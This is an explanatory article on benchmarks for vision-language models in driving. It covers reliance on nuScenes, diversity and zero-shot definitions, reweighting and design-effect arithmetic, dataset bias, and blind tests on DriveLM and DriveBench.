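# Benchmark diversity and the testing of zero-shot generalisation in vision-language models for driving

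## How vision-language models are tested for driving

A vision-language model (VLM) is a machine-learning model that takes images or video together with text and answers in text. General-purpose VLMs learn from very large collections of web material. Researchers adapt them to driving, hoping this broad background will help a car cope with situations missing from its own training recordings. They compare the models on benchmarks, which are fixed sets of test items with a scoring rule. A typical driving benchmark consists of pictures from a test car's cameras, questions about the pictures, and reference answers. Many of the benchmarks take their pictures from a single recording project in Boston and Singapore, so it is unclear how well a good score predicts performance on a street in Mumbai or a motorway at night.

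### From a camera image to an answer or an action

Most VLMs have three parts, described in Hu, Liu and colleagues' 2025 survey, *Vision-Language-Action Models for Autonomous Driving*. A vision encoder turns the picture into lists of numbers, a connecting network aligns those numbers with the ones a language model uses for words, and the language model writes the answer.

Driving questions usually belong to perception (what is on the road now), prediction (what other road users will do next) or planning (what the car itself should do). *DriveLM* (Sima, Renz and colleagues, 2023) gives examples of all three, marking each object by its camera and its position in the picture. One perception question is about the moving status of a marked object, and the reference answer is "going ahead". A prediction question is whether a marked object will be in the moving direction of the ego vehicle, the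 car that carries the cameras, and the reference answer is yes. For planning, the model has to list safe actions for the ego vehicle, and the reference answer is to slow down gradually without braking or to keep the same speed.

A vision-language-action model (VLA) is a VLM with an extension that outputs driving actions or a planned path. Hu and colleagues write this as *a* = *H*(*F*(*x*)). The input *x* consists of camera images, often the ego status (the car's current state, such as its speed, acceleration and steering angle), and sometimes an instruction, such as to turn left at the next junction. *F* is the VLM, and *H* converts the VLM's internal result into an action *a*, which may be a list of future positions, called waypoints, or direct commands for steering, throttle and brake. A text model can also produce a path. Sima and colleagues divided the range of possible coordinates into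 256 bins, gave each bin its own entry in the model's vocabulary, and trained the model to write out paths as it would write words. In other designs, the VLM only supplies guidance, and separate planning software works out the path.

A question-and-answer benchmark tests *F* but not *H*. A model can name the right manoeuvre and still plot a poor path, which such a benchmark would not detect. Hu and colleagues list this step from understanding to action as one of the field's open problems.

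### How researchers make a benchmark

Testing starts with recorded drives. The most important for this subject are in nuScenes, a dataset that the self-driving taxi company nuTonomy released in full in 2019. Drivers took two identically equipped Renault Zoe electric cars through Boston and three districts of Singapore (Caesar, Bankiti and colleagues, *nuScenes*, 2019). Each car had six cameras covering the full circle, five radars and a lidar, which is a laser range scanner. From about 15 hours of driving, the team picked 1,000 scenes by hand, each 20 seconds long, or roughly 5.5 hours in all. They looked for interesting scenes, such as those with busy junctions, construction sites, jaywalkers or ambulances. Annotators then drew boxes around objects of 23 classes in two frames per second, about 40,000 frames in total. Of those frames, 55% are from Boston and 45% from Singapore. Rain was falling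 in 19.4% of them, and 11.6% were recorded at night.

A program can write the questions if the recordings already have labels, as in *NuScenes-QA* (Qian, Chen and colleagues, 2023). For each labelled frame, the program lists the objects and their attributes, and uses the boxes to work out where objects are relative to one another, such as in front, behind or to the front left. It then fills in one of 66 templates to produce a question like "What is the moving thing to the front left of the stopped bus?" and takes the answer from the labels. The templates cover five types of question: whether something exists, how many there are, what an object is, what state it is in, and how two things compare.

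The method yields 459,941 question-answer pairs, of which 83,337 are for testing. That sounds enormous, and the visual material behind it is much smaller. The test questions concern 6,019 frames, which at two frames per second is about 50 minutes of driving, with some 14 questions to each frame. (Qian and colleagues call every frame a "scene", so their 34,000 scenes are not comparable with the 1,000 scenes of nuScenes itself.)

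Sima and colleagues relied much more on people to build the nuScenes part of DriveLM. Annotators with driving experience picked out 4,871 frames that were rich in information or showed signs of a coming change, chose the objects that mattered to the driver, and answered questions from templates designed by five experts. Only some of the perception answers came directly from existing labels. This part has about 91 question-answer pairs per frame. A second part of DriveLM uses CARLA, a driving simulator, where rules generate all the answers.

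The last part of a benchmark is its scoring rule. A computer can count the correct answers to multiple-choice or one-word questions, but free text is harder to score. Sima and colleagues used SPICE, which measures how closely the structure of an answer matches the reference text, and also had ChatGPT-3.5 grade each answer for meaning. Li, Tian and colleagues objected to both methods in *Fine-Grained Evaluation of Large Vision-Language Models in Autonomous Driving* (2025). They point out that measures of textual similarity can give similar marks to sentences with opposite meanings, and that ChatGPT's grades vary from one run to the next. Their benchmark, VLADBench, mostly uses questions with a fixed list of choices.

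### Open loop and closed loop

An open-loop test is one of two ways to score a model that outputs a path. The model receives recorded images and proposes a path, typically for the next three seconds, and the scorer compares it with the path the human driver took. The usual measures are the distance between the two paths in metres and how often the proposed path would hit something. The recording continues regardless of what the model proposes. If the proposed path drifts towards the kerb, the next frame still shows the view from the middle of the lane, so small errors never build up.

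In a closed-loop test, the model's actions change what it sees next, so errors can accumulate as they do on a road. These tests normally run in a simulator such as CARLA. Measures include the share of the route completed, the share of trips that reach their goal, and a driving score that reduces route completion by a penalty for collisions and other infractions. Hu and colleagues note that simulated sensor noise, lighting and traffic behaviour differ from those on real roads. Question answering on recorded images is also open loop, since the model's answers don't affect the next image.

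### How many benchmarks share a source

The table below combines a comparison by Li and colleagues with one from *GEODRIVE-BENCH* (Ma, Xiao and Jiang, 2026), which introduces a benchmark of traffic rules in six countries. A "source" is the original driving dataset from which a benchmark takes its images. The question counts are rounded and cover only the test portions.

| Benchmark | Source | Countries | Test questions | Task categories |
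|---|---|---|---|---|
| nuScenes-QA | nuScenes | US, Singapore | 83,000 | 5 |
| DriveLM | nuScenes | US, Singapore (plus simulation) | 15,000 | 4 |
| DriveBench | nuScenes | US, Singapore | 20,000–21,000 | 5 |
| NuInstruct | nuScenes | US, Singapore | 16,000 | 17 |
| CODA-LM | CODA | China | 1,500 or 4,800 | 3 |
| LingoQA | own recordings | UK | 1,000 | 4 |
| IDKB | internet | not listed | 20,000 | 4 |

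The two comparisons disagree about the size of CODA-LM, hence the two figures. Neither lists nuScenes as a source for CODA-LM, LingoQA or IDKB.

Li and colleagues compare eight earlier benchmarks. Four use only nuScenes, and another, MME-RealWorld, uses it in part. The four that use only nuScenes contain about 135,000 of the roughly 162,000 test questions, or 83%. That percentage somewhat exaggerates the concentration, because nuScenes-QA supplies half of all the questions and a program wrote them with little effort. By number of benchmarks, the share is half. In the list by Ma and colleagues, seven of ten earlier benchmarks have real images only from the United States and Singapore, two only from China, and one from four countries.

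Both lists come from people presenting a broader benchmark, who have some interest in making other benchmarks look narrow. But the nuScenes team's own paper, *nuScenes Revisited* (Fong, Liong and colleagues, 2025), supports them on this point. It lists seven language datasets that extend nuScenes, starting with Talk2Car in 2019. nuScenes is attractive because academics may use it free of charge and its labels let a program generate hundreds of thousands of questions and answers. Some datasets are exceptions to the pattern, such as Impromptu VLA, which Hu and colleagues describe as combining eight public driving datasets.

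Most nuScenes test images come from streets that also appear in the training images. Fong and colleagues explain that the training, validation and test portions all cover the same districts, and they cite other researchers' count that over 80% of validation and test samples lie less than 5 metres from a training sample. They defend this overlap for perception and planning because nuScenes grew out of a taxi service confined to districts mapped in advance, and they think a model for such a service should fit its own streets closely. They consider the overlap a fault only for mapping tasks, where the background matters most. Their defence seems reasonable for a taxi that never leaves its district, but it does not justify using the same test portion to judge how a VLM will drive elsewhere.

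Fong and colleagues also compared validation and test scores for 32 object detectors across three datasets. The correlation was 99.7% for nuScenes, 89.8% for Waymo's dataset and 82.4% for KITTI, an older German dataset. Rankings on nuScenes are therefore very stable, which is useful in a leaderboard. But this stability is expected because the validation and test sets have nearly the same content, and it is not evidence that the rankings would hold in a third city.

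### Three kinds of diversity

A benchmark's coverage is the set of places, conditions, tasks and sources it includes, and their proportions. "Diverse" coverage can mean several things, and a benchmark may well be diverse in one way and narrow in another.

*Domain diversity* is the spread of places, weather and road types. nuScenes is fairly diverse, covering two countries, left- and right-hand traffic, rain and darkness. But it has no high-speed roads; Fong and colleagues describe its scenes as urban and suburban driving below highway speeds.

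*Task diversity* is the range of abilities that a benchmark's questions test. NuInstruct has high task diversity, with 17 task categories, but all its images come from nuScenes.

*Source diversity* is the number of original datasets a benchmark draws on and how evenly it draws on them. It is distinct from domain diversity because each dataset has its own cameras, scene selection and labelling practices, which a model can get used to. For example, the nuScenes team cropped the top 300 pixels from every camera image and removed the box around any object that neither lidar nor radar had detected. A benchmark drawn from five datasets, all filmed on sunny afternoons in California, would have high source diversity but little domain diversity.

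In practice, source and domain tend to change together, which makes results hard to interpret. For example, Waymo's recordings come from different cities than those of nuScenes and have no rear camera views. If a system that normally uses camera views from all around the car does worse on Waymo's recordings, the unfamiliar streets or the missing views could be the reason.

### Three meanings of zero-shot

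Researchers call a test zero-shot when the model has had no training on examples from the test's own task or dataset. That leaves room for at least three meanings:

- No training on this *dataset*. The model has learned from other driving recordings, perhaps with the very same kinds of question.
- No training on this *task*. A model might have learned to count cars in nuScenes frames and then face planning questions about the same frames. The question is new to it and the street is not.
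- No training on *driving* at all. A general-purpose VLM answers driving questions as it comes.

Sima and colleagues use "zero-shot" in two of these senses in one paper. They trained their model, DriveLM-Agent, on nuScenes and ran it without further training on 1,000 frames from Waymo's dataset, which is zero-shot with respect to the dataset. They also gave DriveLM's questions to BLIP-2, the general-purpose VLM from which they had made DriveLM-Agent, without fine-tuning it on those questions. On the nuScenes part, BLIP-2 scored 43 under ChatGPT's grading and DriveLM-Agent scored 71. On SPICE, which measures how closely an answer's structure matches the reference answer, they scored 4.3 and 42.6. The two scales are not directly comparable, but the much wider gap on SPICE suggests that fine-tuning partly taught the model how to phrase its answers as expected. A low zero-shot score of this kind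 may therefore understate what a model can recognise in an image.

The third meaning, "no training on driving", is also the hardest to guarantee. Web-scale training data is bound to contain street scenes, and it may include nuScenes, which has been publicly available since 2019. For a large commercial model, the phrase can usually mean only that nobody deliberately fine-tuned the model for driving.

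### The claim to be examined

Li and colleagues propose VLADBench as an alternative to benchmarks that they consider "overly homogeneous". They argue that narrow data restrict the evaluation of zero-shot generalisation and of performance in rare, awkward situations (corner cases). A diverse benchmark would better expose the weaknesses of VLMs and reduce testing bias, a systematic difference between a benchmark score and performance on the scenes that the score is meant to represent.

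It is close to true by definition that a narrow benchmark cannot measure performance on scenes unlike its own. The further claim that narrow benchmarks hide weaknesses requires evidence that models do worse on the missing scenes, and it could turn out to be false. If a model drove equally well everywhere, a score from Boston and Singapore would happen to be accurate for Mumbai too. The comparison of sources that Li and colleagues offer in support establishes that many benchmarks are narrow, but it cannot establish how misleading their scores are.

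Li and colleagues also do not separate the kinds of diversity or say which meaning of zero-shot they intend. Their benchmark, VLADBench, broadens both the tasks and the image sources, with 29 tasks and images from 12 datasets, including nuScenes. If a model scores lower on it than on an older benchmark, the cause could be unfamiliar scenes, unfamiliar kinds of question, or harder questions.

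## What a score on one set of scenes implies about other scenes

A benchmark score is an average over test items, so it depends on which items the benchmark contains and in what proportions. Some arithmetic shows roughly how misleading such an average can be.

### The same accuracies with different weights

Suppose the test items fall into subgroups, meaning parts that share a feature such as a country, a task or a weather condition. Subgroup *i* makes up a share *wᵢ* of the items, and the model's accuracy on it is *aᵢ*. The benchmark score *S* is the sum of weight times accuracy:

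*S* = Σ *wᵢaᵢ*

The roads where someone wants to use the model, the target, contain the same subgroups in other proportions, *vᵢ*. If the accuracies carry over, the score on the target is *T* = Σ *vᵢaᵢ*, and subtraction gives

*T* − *S* = Σ (*vᵢ* − *wᵢ*)*aᵢ*

Part of testing bias comes from differences between the proportions of each subgroup in the benchmark and in the scenes it is meant to represent. This part is zero if the proportions match. It is also zero if the model is equally accurate in every subgroup, because the differences in proportion add up to zero. The benchmark score is too high when the model is weak in the subgroups that the benchmark under-represents.

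The numbers in this example are invented:

| | Share of benchmark | Share of target | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| City, daytime | 80% | 50% | 90% | 84% |
| City, night | 15% | 25% | 60% | 72% |
| Motorway | 5% | 25% | 50% | 70% |
| **Benchmark score** | | | 83.5% | 81.5% |
| **Score on the target** | | | 72.5% | 77.5% |

Model A scores 2 points higher than Model B on the benchmark and 5 points lower on the target, although neither model has changed. A much smaller change in the mix of scenes would eliminate A's lead. The two models tie when roughly 71% of scenes are daytime city, 18% are night and 11% are motorway.

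A swap like this requires each model to be better somewhere. If A had also been ahead at night and on motorways, no set of weights could have put B in front. *When Both Sides Adapt* (2026) proves a limit on such reversals for chat services, whose users change their questions to suit the model. A ranking can reverse only if the lead is smaller than the distance between the two mixes of questions, multiplied by the range of performance across question types. Similar reasoning works for A's lead. Moving from the benchmark to the target shifts 30% of the weight, and A's lead ranges from +6 points to −20 across scene types, a span of 26. Reweighting can therefore move the overall lead by at most 0.30 × 26 = 7.8 points, which could reverse a lead of 2 points but not a lead of 10.

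*Target-Aware Sequential Inference* (2026) compares three ways of weighting the results of 15 language models on MMLU, an exam-style test in 57 subjects. The researchers weighted the subjects equally, then by number of questions, then with double weight on science and mathematics. The leader's score ranged from 77.6% to 79.7%, but the ranking stayed the same. It is unsurprising that the leader stayed first, because it was about 10 points ahead of the runner-up under all three schemes.

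Rankings change more easily on crowded leaderboards. *BenchScope* (2026) examines a leaderboard of language models that averages six benchmarks. Dropping the most redundant benchmark produced a ranking close to the original overall (a rank correlation of 0.946, where 1 is perfect agreement), but the leader fell to fourth place and 1,477 models moved by more than 100 places. The choice of benchmarks also affected the ranking more than the choice of weights. For driving, that would make the choice of test scenes more important than how they are balanced.

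### When part of the target has no test items

nuScenes has no high-speed roads. For a car that will do 40% of its driving on motorways, a benchmark built only on nuScenes leaves at least 40% of the target untested. Call the untested share *m*, the accuracy on it *U*, and let *S* now be the accuracy on the tested part, weighted as on the target. Then

*T* = (1 − *m*)*S* + *mU*

Suppose a model's accuracy is *S* on the kinds of scene a benchmark covers and *U* on all other kinds, which make up a share *m* of the scenes in driving. The test results give no information about *U*, which could be anything from 0 to 1. The model's overall accuracy therefore lies between (1 − *m*)*S* and (1 − *m*)*S* + *m*. If *S* = 90% and *m* = 40%, the range is 54% to 94%. The width of the range is always *m*, however many questions the benchmark has.

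Statisticians have known the method for a long time. Ding's textbook *A First Course in Causal Inference* (2023) traces it to William Cochran, who tried it in 1953 on surveys with missing answers and gave it up because the ranges were so wide. The economist Charles Manski revived it in 1990 for estimating the effects of treatments. Cochran's complaint is a reasonable one. Hardly anybody believes that a model with 90% accuracy in the city would get every motorway question wrong. But that belief is an assumption about motorways, and the method makes it visible. Adding assumptions one at a time narrows the range:

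| Assumption about the untested part | Range for overall accuracy |
|---|---|
| None | 54–94% |
| Accuracy is at least 25%, as from guessing among four choices | 64–94% |
| It is also no higher than on the tested part | 64–90% |
| It is also at most 20 points lower than on the tested part | 82–90% |

The first assumption, that a model does at least as well as guessing, is fairly safe for multiple-choice questions, though a systematically misled model can do worse. The second, that unfamiliar scenes are no easier, is often plausible but could fail here, since a motorway has no pedestrians or crossings to ask about. Most of the narrowing comes from the last row, and its 20-point figure needs supporting evidence, such as tests of similar models on motorways.

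Another option is to assume smoothness, meaning that accuracy changes only gradually as scenes change. *Off-policy evaluation beyond overlap* (2023) describes how such an assumption can narrow the range where there are no data. The assumption would be reasonable for dusk, which lies between day and night. It seems much weaker for a country with different road signs, because no series of small steps connects the signs in the test to the new ones.

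Reweighting cannot correct for a subgroup that is missing altogether. Researchers could count each motorway scene more heavily if the benchmark had a few, but it has none. *Persona-Augmented Benchmarking* (2025) describes a reweighting method that restores the original balance of easy and hard questions after some have dropped out.

A small amount of new data is far more useful. Suppose researchers pick 100 motorway scenes at random from the target, ask one question about each, and the model gets 70% right. The 95% margin of error on that figure is about 9 points. Motorways make up 40% of the target, so the overall score is 82%, give or take 3.6 points (ignoring the error in *S* itself). A hundred questions have narrowed the range of possible overall scores from 40 points to about 7, which a hundred thousand more questions about city streets could not have done. This is probably the best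 statistical argument for diverse benchmarks, and it holds even if the model does perfectly well on motorways.

Comparisons between models have the same weakness. When model A leads model B by 5 points on the tested 60% of the target scenes, B is still better overall if it leads by more than 7.5 points on the other 40%. In *Which population does a benchmark ranking describe?*, Justin Li (2026) derived break-even points of this kind and examined ten benchmarks for recommendation, document retrieval and knowledge graphs (databases of linked facts). Seven of them left out between 20% and 99.97% of the units they were meant to represent.

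The benchmark WN18RR asks models to fill in missing links between word meanings from WordNet, a dictionary database. WordNet is still available in full, so it was possible to test the effect of the meanings the benchmark leaves out. Justin Li compared five trained models and a simple popularity rule, first with only the benchmark's own word meanings as possible answers and then with the excluded ones added. On average, the excluded meanings made up 63% of the possible answers. Only one of the 15 pairs changed order, and those two were nearly tied. One led by 0.006 on a scale from 0 to 1 in the first test, and the other led by 0.010 in the second. The reversal did not appear on a second common measure. A benchmark can evidently leave out most of a population with little effect on how models rank. Links between words have little in common with roads, so whether the same is true for driving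 would have to be measured.

### Why more questions do not replace more scenes

Many of the 83,337 test questions in nuScenes-QA share a picture with other questions, so they are not independent. If a model mistakes a parked lorry for a moving one, it may get several questions about that lorry wrong.

Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, treats test questions as a random sample from a much larger set of possible questions and shows how to calculate the margin of error when they come in groups. In the simplest case, every scene has *n* questions, and ρ is the correlation between the scores on two questions about the same scene. Grouping then multiplies the variance of the overall score by

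1 + (*n* − 1)ρ

which statisticians call the design effect. If ρ is 0, the questions are as good as independent. If ρ is 1, the model gets either all or none of a scene's questions right, and each scene counts as one question.

A benchmark with 20,000 questions, 20 for each of 1,000 scenes, and ρ = 0.3 has a design effect of 1 + 19 × 0.3 = 6.7, so its questions carry as much information as about 2,990 independent ones. At an accuracy of 80%, the margin of error is 1.4 points, rather than the 0.6 points obtained by treating all the questions as independent. Doubling the questions to 40 per scene raises the equivalent number only to about 3,150, and adding still more cannot raise it above 1,000/ρ, or about 3,333. Spreading the original 20,000 questions over 2,000 scenes, at 10 per scene, raises it to about 5,400.

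The value 0.3 is an assumption, but it is realistic for some tests. Miller measured the effect of grouping on three language tests using Anthropic's models. On MGSM, which has each mathematics problem in ten languages, grouping made the standard error 1.88 times as large, which implies a ρ of about 0.28. On DROP, where many questions concern the same passage, grouping made the standard error 3.05 times as large, which implies a ρ of roughly 0.5. On RACE-H, another reading test, grouping made little difference, with a ρ of about 0.1. The ρ for driving questions could fall inside or outside this range.

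Frames from the same recording also resemble one another. The 50 minutes of test material in nuScenes-QA come from about 150 recordings, with an average of over 550 questions each. Even if the correlation within a recording were as low as 0.05, the 83,337 questions would carry about as much information as 2,900 independent ones.

These calculations cover only random error. They estimate how much the score might change with other scenes from the same places and cameras. A benchmark drawn entirely from nuScenes samples only one dataset, so its results cannot be used to estimate how much scores vary between datasets.

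### Dataset bias and shortcuts

The weighting formula works only if accuracies carry over, so a model that is 72% accurate at night in the benchmark must also be 72% accurate at night on the target. Computer vision researchers have doubted this for at least 15 years, because models can learn features peculiar to a dataset.

In *Unbiased Look at Dataset Bias*, Torralba and Efros (2011) describe a test called "Name That Dataset", in which they trained a simple classifier on 1,000 images from each of 12 well-known datasets to identify which dataset an image came from. It was right 39% of the time on new images, against 8% for guessing. When they repeated the test with only cropped images of cars from five datasets, it was right 61% of the time, against 20% for guessing. The car images differed between datasets; for example, Caltech-101 had mostly side views, and ImageNet had many racing cars.

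They then trained classifiers on each of six datasets and tested them on all six. For finding images that contain a car, the average score was 53.4% when training and test images came from the same dataset and 27.5% when they did not. In car detection, where the classifier has to locate the car within the image, the detector with the highest score on its own dataset did worst on the others. It was trained on Caltech-101, and it scored 100% on that dataset's test images but averaged 22.2% on the other datasets. The detector trained on PASCAL had the best average on the other datasets, 59.4%, although it scored only 62.1% on its own.

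Some of these differences reflect how hard each dataset is. Person classifiers trained on PASCAL or ImageNet scored higher on the other datasets, a few of which were very easy. A fall in score from one dataset to another therefore reflects differences in difficulty as well as unfamiliarity. The methods also predate the widespread use of deep learning, so we can infer little about a modern VLM from the percentages.

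Torralba and Efros distinguished several kinds of bias, and nuScenes has examples of at least three. Selection bias comes from how people choose the images, such as the nuScenes team's preference for interesting scenes. Capture bias comes from how people take the pictures, such as using the same six cameras in the same positions. Label bias comes from annotators' conventions, such as removing the boxes around objects that neither lidar nor radar detected.

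Larger datasets have not made it harder to identify which dataset an image came from. In *A Decade's Battle on Dataset Bias*, Liu and He (2024) trained a modern network to tell apart images from three huge web collections. It reached 84.7% accuracy, against 33.3% for guessing, and they suspected real differences in what the images show. In *What Are We Really Measuring?*, Saleknia and Sabokrou (2026) found that image size explains much of this accuracy. The collections differ in typical image size, and shrinking every image to a common size leaves faint traces of its original size. Trained classifiers assigned 75–83% of 1,000 meaningless 100 × 100 pixel textures to the collection in which that size is common. When Saleknia and Sabokrou grouped real images by content, without using the dataset labels, the groups matched the datasets only 47% of the time. Content may still differ more than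 that figure suggests, since a simple classifier trained on the same content features reached 67%.

nuScenes, Waymo's dataset and BDD100K (100,000 clips from a range of cities and weather conditions) differ in sensors, resolution and colour grading, which complicates the case for source diversity. *Asleep at the Wheel* (2026) warns that a test across driving datasets can reward a model for picking up on such differences in appearance. Unfamiliar streets and unfamiliar cameras both matter to a carmaker, but they need different remedies.

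*Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues, 2020) gave the broader problem its current name, shortcut learning. A shortcut is a rule that scores well on a standard benchmark but fails under other conditions. In the paper's toy example, a network learned to tell stars from moons in pictures where stars always appeared at the top right or bottom left, and moons at the top left or bottom right. It did very well on new pictures with the same layout. When the positions changed, it could only guess, because it had learned only where the shapes appeared. The paper also cites a pneumonia detector that had learned to recognise which hospital an X-ray came from, partly from a metal token visible on the scan, and relied on that hospital's pneumonia rate.

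If the training and test images have the same regularities, even a large test cannot distinguish a shortcut from the intended ability. Since most nuScenes test samples lie within 5 metres of a training sample, a model fine-tuned on nuScenes could in principle learn that cars usually wait at a particular junction. Another possible shortcut is to give the most common answer, which matters for DriveLM because its answers are unevenly distributed.

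For these reasons Geirhos and colleagues recommend out-of-distribution tests, in which the test cases differ from the training data in some relevant way. They say a good test differs clearly from the training data, has a well-defined correct solution, and is hard for most current models. The third condition makes sense for finding weaknesses, but it means the results can't be used to estimate how models do on unfamiliar scenes in general, because the tests are selected partly for being ones that models struggle with.

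Lin, Bai and colleagues (2026) built *OODBench*, a test of general-purpose VLMs with about 40,000 yes-or-no items on common types of object. To find unusual cases, they used other image-and-text models to pick out objects that matched their labels poorly, such as those in the background or with odd shapes, and people then checked the selection. Ten VLMs did notably worse on these items than on ordinary ones, so a familiar category does not guarantee a correct answer. But because the selection favoured items that related models found hard, the size of the drop is not a reliable estimate of how much performance would fall on a new road.

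### The case for narrow benchmarks

A narrow benchmark uses similar cameras, labels and streets throughout, which makes it easier to attribute a difference between two models' scores to the models themselves. If a team changes its vision encoder and wants to know whether the new one counts pedestrians better, a thousand counting questions about similar city scenes will show this more clearly than a mixture of 29 tasks from 12 datasets.

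Comparisons on a fixed set of questions can also be very precise. Miller recommends analysing the difference between two models' scores on each question instead of comparing their averages, because models tend to score poorly on the same questions. If the two models' scores are equally spread out and have a correlation of 0.5, this halves the variance of the comparison. This overlap is common in broad benchmarks too, but a narrow benchmark can use all its questions for a single comparison.

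*Inherent Trade-Offs between Diversity and Stability in Multi-Task Benchmarks* (Zhang and Hardt, 2024) provides the most direct evidence against diversity. Zhang and Hardt examined 18 sets of language and vision benchmarks that combine several tasks into one ranking. The more diverse the set, the more its ranking changed after alterations that should not matter. One such alteration replaces some of a task's reference answers with random ones. The order of the models on that task stays the same, but their scores move closer together, so the task has less influence on the average. In rankings based on how often one model beats another, adding another model could reorder the existing ones.

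This is a serious problem for anyone who wants a single ranking of models. It applies less directly to driving scenes, because Zhang and Hardt measure diversity by how much the ranking of models differs between tasks. A benchmark with scenes from 12 countries would have no diversity in this sense if the models ranked the same in every country. Where rankings do differ between countries, the instability comes from combining them into one. *ReLE* (2026) describes the same sensitivity among 304 Chinese language models, whose ranks changed a great deal as the researchers shifted weight between general, professional and reasoning abilities, though the researchers concede that some change is mathematically inevitable.

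Covering more conditions also leaves fewer questions for each one, if the benchmark stays the same size. A benchmark of 10,000 questions spread evenly over six countries, five tasks, and day and night would have 60 combinations with about 167 questions each. At 80% accuracy, the margin of error for one combination would be 6 points if the questions were independent, and 9 points if there were five per scene with a within-scene correlation of ρ = 0.3. By chance alone, about three of the 60 results would fall outside their margins, and those are the ones most likely to attract attention.

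Label accuracy may also differ between countries. If 10% of the reference answers are wrong in one country and 2% in another, a perfect model will appear 8 points worse in the first. The overall score also depends on how results are weighted, and weighting all questions or all countries equally does not reflect where a particular car will drive. Equal weight per question favours the source that supplied the most questions, while equal weight per country gives a small country as much influence as a large one.

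A narrow benchmark is better for measuring one ability, checking that a new version of a model has not become worse, and predicting performance in the places where the images came from, as with the robotaxi service that nuScenes was designed around. A broad benchmark is better for choosing a model to use somewhere new and for finding where a model fails. A broad benchmark made up of several narrow ones, each large enough to give a usable result, keeps much of the precision of a narrow one.

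The makers of the broad benchmark have to publish results by subgroup for it to serve any of its purposes. An overall average combines many accuracies using one set of weights, and a buyer cannot recover the individual accuracies from it. In the invented example above, a buyer choosing a model for a lorry that drives only on motorways would pick model A from the overall averages of 83.5% and 81.5%, but model B from the individual rows. *How Reusable Are Benchmarks with Richer Feedback?* (2026) formalises this arrangement by giving each model a profile of results, one for each task, to which users apply their own weights. Accuracy by country, which Ma and colleagues report for GEODRIVE-BENCH, can serve as such a profile if each figure comes with the number of separate scenes behind it.

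## Question-answering tests with the image removed

A breakdown of scores by country or task is useful only if the model needed the image to answer the questions. Researchers check this with a blind test, in which they repeat the same questions without the camera image and compare the scores. In *SAW-Bench* (2026), a benchmark of situated awareness, the blind model receives only the question, the instructions and the answer options. Any score above chance must come from the wording or from general knowledge, such as the fact that most cars on a road are driving forwards.

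### Reading a blind score

A model with a high blind score can answer many questions without the image, but it may still use the image when it has one. The models in *HumanVQA* (2026), which has 960 questions about general images, got 49–60% right without the image and 57–94% with it, so the model that reached 94% must have gained at least 34 points from the image. To separate the use of the image from the ability to answer without it, the researchers recalculated one of their measures for each model using only the questions it had missed when blind, which numbered between 317 and 498.

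A small gap between the scores with and without the image is also ambiguous, because the image may not contain the answer. *Qwen-Drive-1.0* (2026), which introduces a driving model, states that many reference answers in driving question sets cannot be inferred from the visual input alone. For example, a single photograph often doesn't show whether a car at a junction is waiting, turning or about to turn. On such a question, a model that interprets the image perfectly may score no higher than one that never receives it.

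### Common answers in DriveLM

The best-known blind test for driving questions concerns the nuScenes part of DriveLM. In *Are VLMs Ready for Autonomous Driving?* (2025), Xie, Kong and colleagues, including DriveLM's first author, Chonghao Sima, counted its multiple-choice answers and found them very uneven. Perception questions ask what a marked road user is doing, and "going ahead" is right more than 90% of the time. Behaviour questions ask what the test car itself will do, and the answer is going straight in 628 of the 799 validation questions (78.6%). The share is almost the same in the training data, so a model that learns to favour that answer in training will score higher on the test.

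Xie and colleagues fine-tuned a version of DriveLM-Agent on the training portion and then removed the image information in two ways. In one run they set every pixel to zero, giving a black image. In the other they set the vision encoder's output to zero, so the language model received no visual signal.

| Input | Perception | Behaviour |
|---|---|---|
| Normal images | 95.6% | 58.8% |
| Black images | 64.9% | 28.2% |
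| Visual features set to zero | 90.7% | 35.9% |
| Random choice | 27.6% | 23.4% |

On perception, the model without visual features does about as well as a rule that always answers "going ahead". Adding the image raises the score by 4.8 points, about half of the 9.3 points the model missed without it. But a benchmark on which removing the image lowers the score by only about 5 points can hardly distinguish a model that interprets images well from one that interprets them badly.

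The score also depends on how the image is removed. The same model scores 26 points lower with black images than with no image features, probably because a black image still produces features, which are unlike any in the training data and disturb the model's habitual answers. A test that used only black images would have badly underestimated how well the model can score from habit alone.

The 78.6% figure for behaviour is easy to misread. Xie and colleagues estimate that always choosing "going straight" would score above 70%, which is correct if only the steering counts. But the answers also give a speed, as in "going straight and driving fast". The most common combination of steering and speed appears in only 189 of the 799 answers (23.7%), and the blind model scored no higher than 35.9%. The blind score above 90% was on the perception questions.

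### DriveBench

To reduce the imbalance, Xie and colleagues built DriveBench from a more even selection of DriveLM's questions. They tested 12 VLMs in 17 settings: the original images, 15 kinds of artificial damage such as fog, motion blur and a failed camera, and no image. The benchmark's 19,200 images and 20,498 questions come from only 200 moments of driving, each with six camera views in 16 versions. The undamaged set has 1,261 questions, including 200 multiple-choice questions on perception and 200 on behaviour.

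Rebalancing made a constant answer much less profitable:

| Constant answer | DriveLM validation | DriveBench |
|---|---|---|
| Perception: "going ahead" | over 90% | 50% |
| Behaviour: "going straight", ignoring speed | 78.6% | about 56% |
| Behaviour: the most common steering and speed | 23.7% | about 17% |

Xie and colleagues deliberately left the common answers in the majority, since they are the majority on real roads. The perception questions offer three choices, so guessing would score 33%, but a model that always answers "going ahead" scores 50%. That is the figure to beat, and few models beat it by much:

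| Model | Perception, with image | Perception, without image |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2-VL-72B | 60.0% | 23.5% |
| GPT-4o | 59.0% | 59.5% |
| Qwen2-VL-7B | 59.0% | 56.5% |
| Phi-3.5 | 56.5% | 58.5% |
| InternVL2-8B | 56.5% | 23.5% |
| LLaVA-NeXT | 55.0% | 34.5% |
| Phi-3 | 54.5% | 17.5% |
| LLaVA-1.5-13B | 50.0% | 50.0% |
| DriveLM-Agent | 40.0% | 23.0% |

With 200 questions, each figure has a margin of error of about 7 points. Only the top three models, when given the image, score clearly better than they would by ignoring it and always answering "going ahead". LLaVA-1.5 does give that answer every time. People got 93.3% right on a sample of 15 of the 200 moments, so most of the questions seem to be answerable from the pictures. All the models date from 2024 or before, so the results are a poor guide to what current ones can do.

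GPT-4o and Qwen2-VL-72B score only a point apart with the image, so the gap between their blind scores does not show that GPT-4o ignores the image and Qwen2-VL-72B uses it. The gap comes from how they respond to questions they cannot answer. Qwen2-VL-72B's blind score of 23.5% is below the 33% expected from guessing, which suggests that it often did not pick an option, while GPT-4o guessed. A blind score therefore depends on both how guessable the questions are and how often the model guesses.

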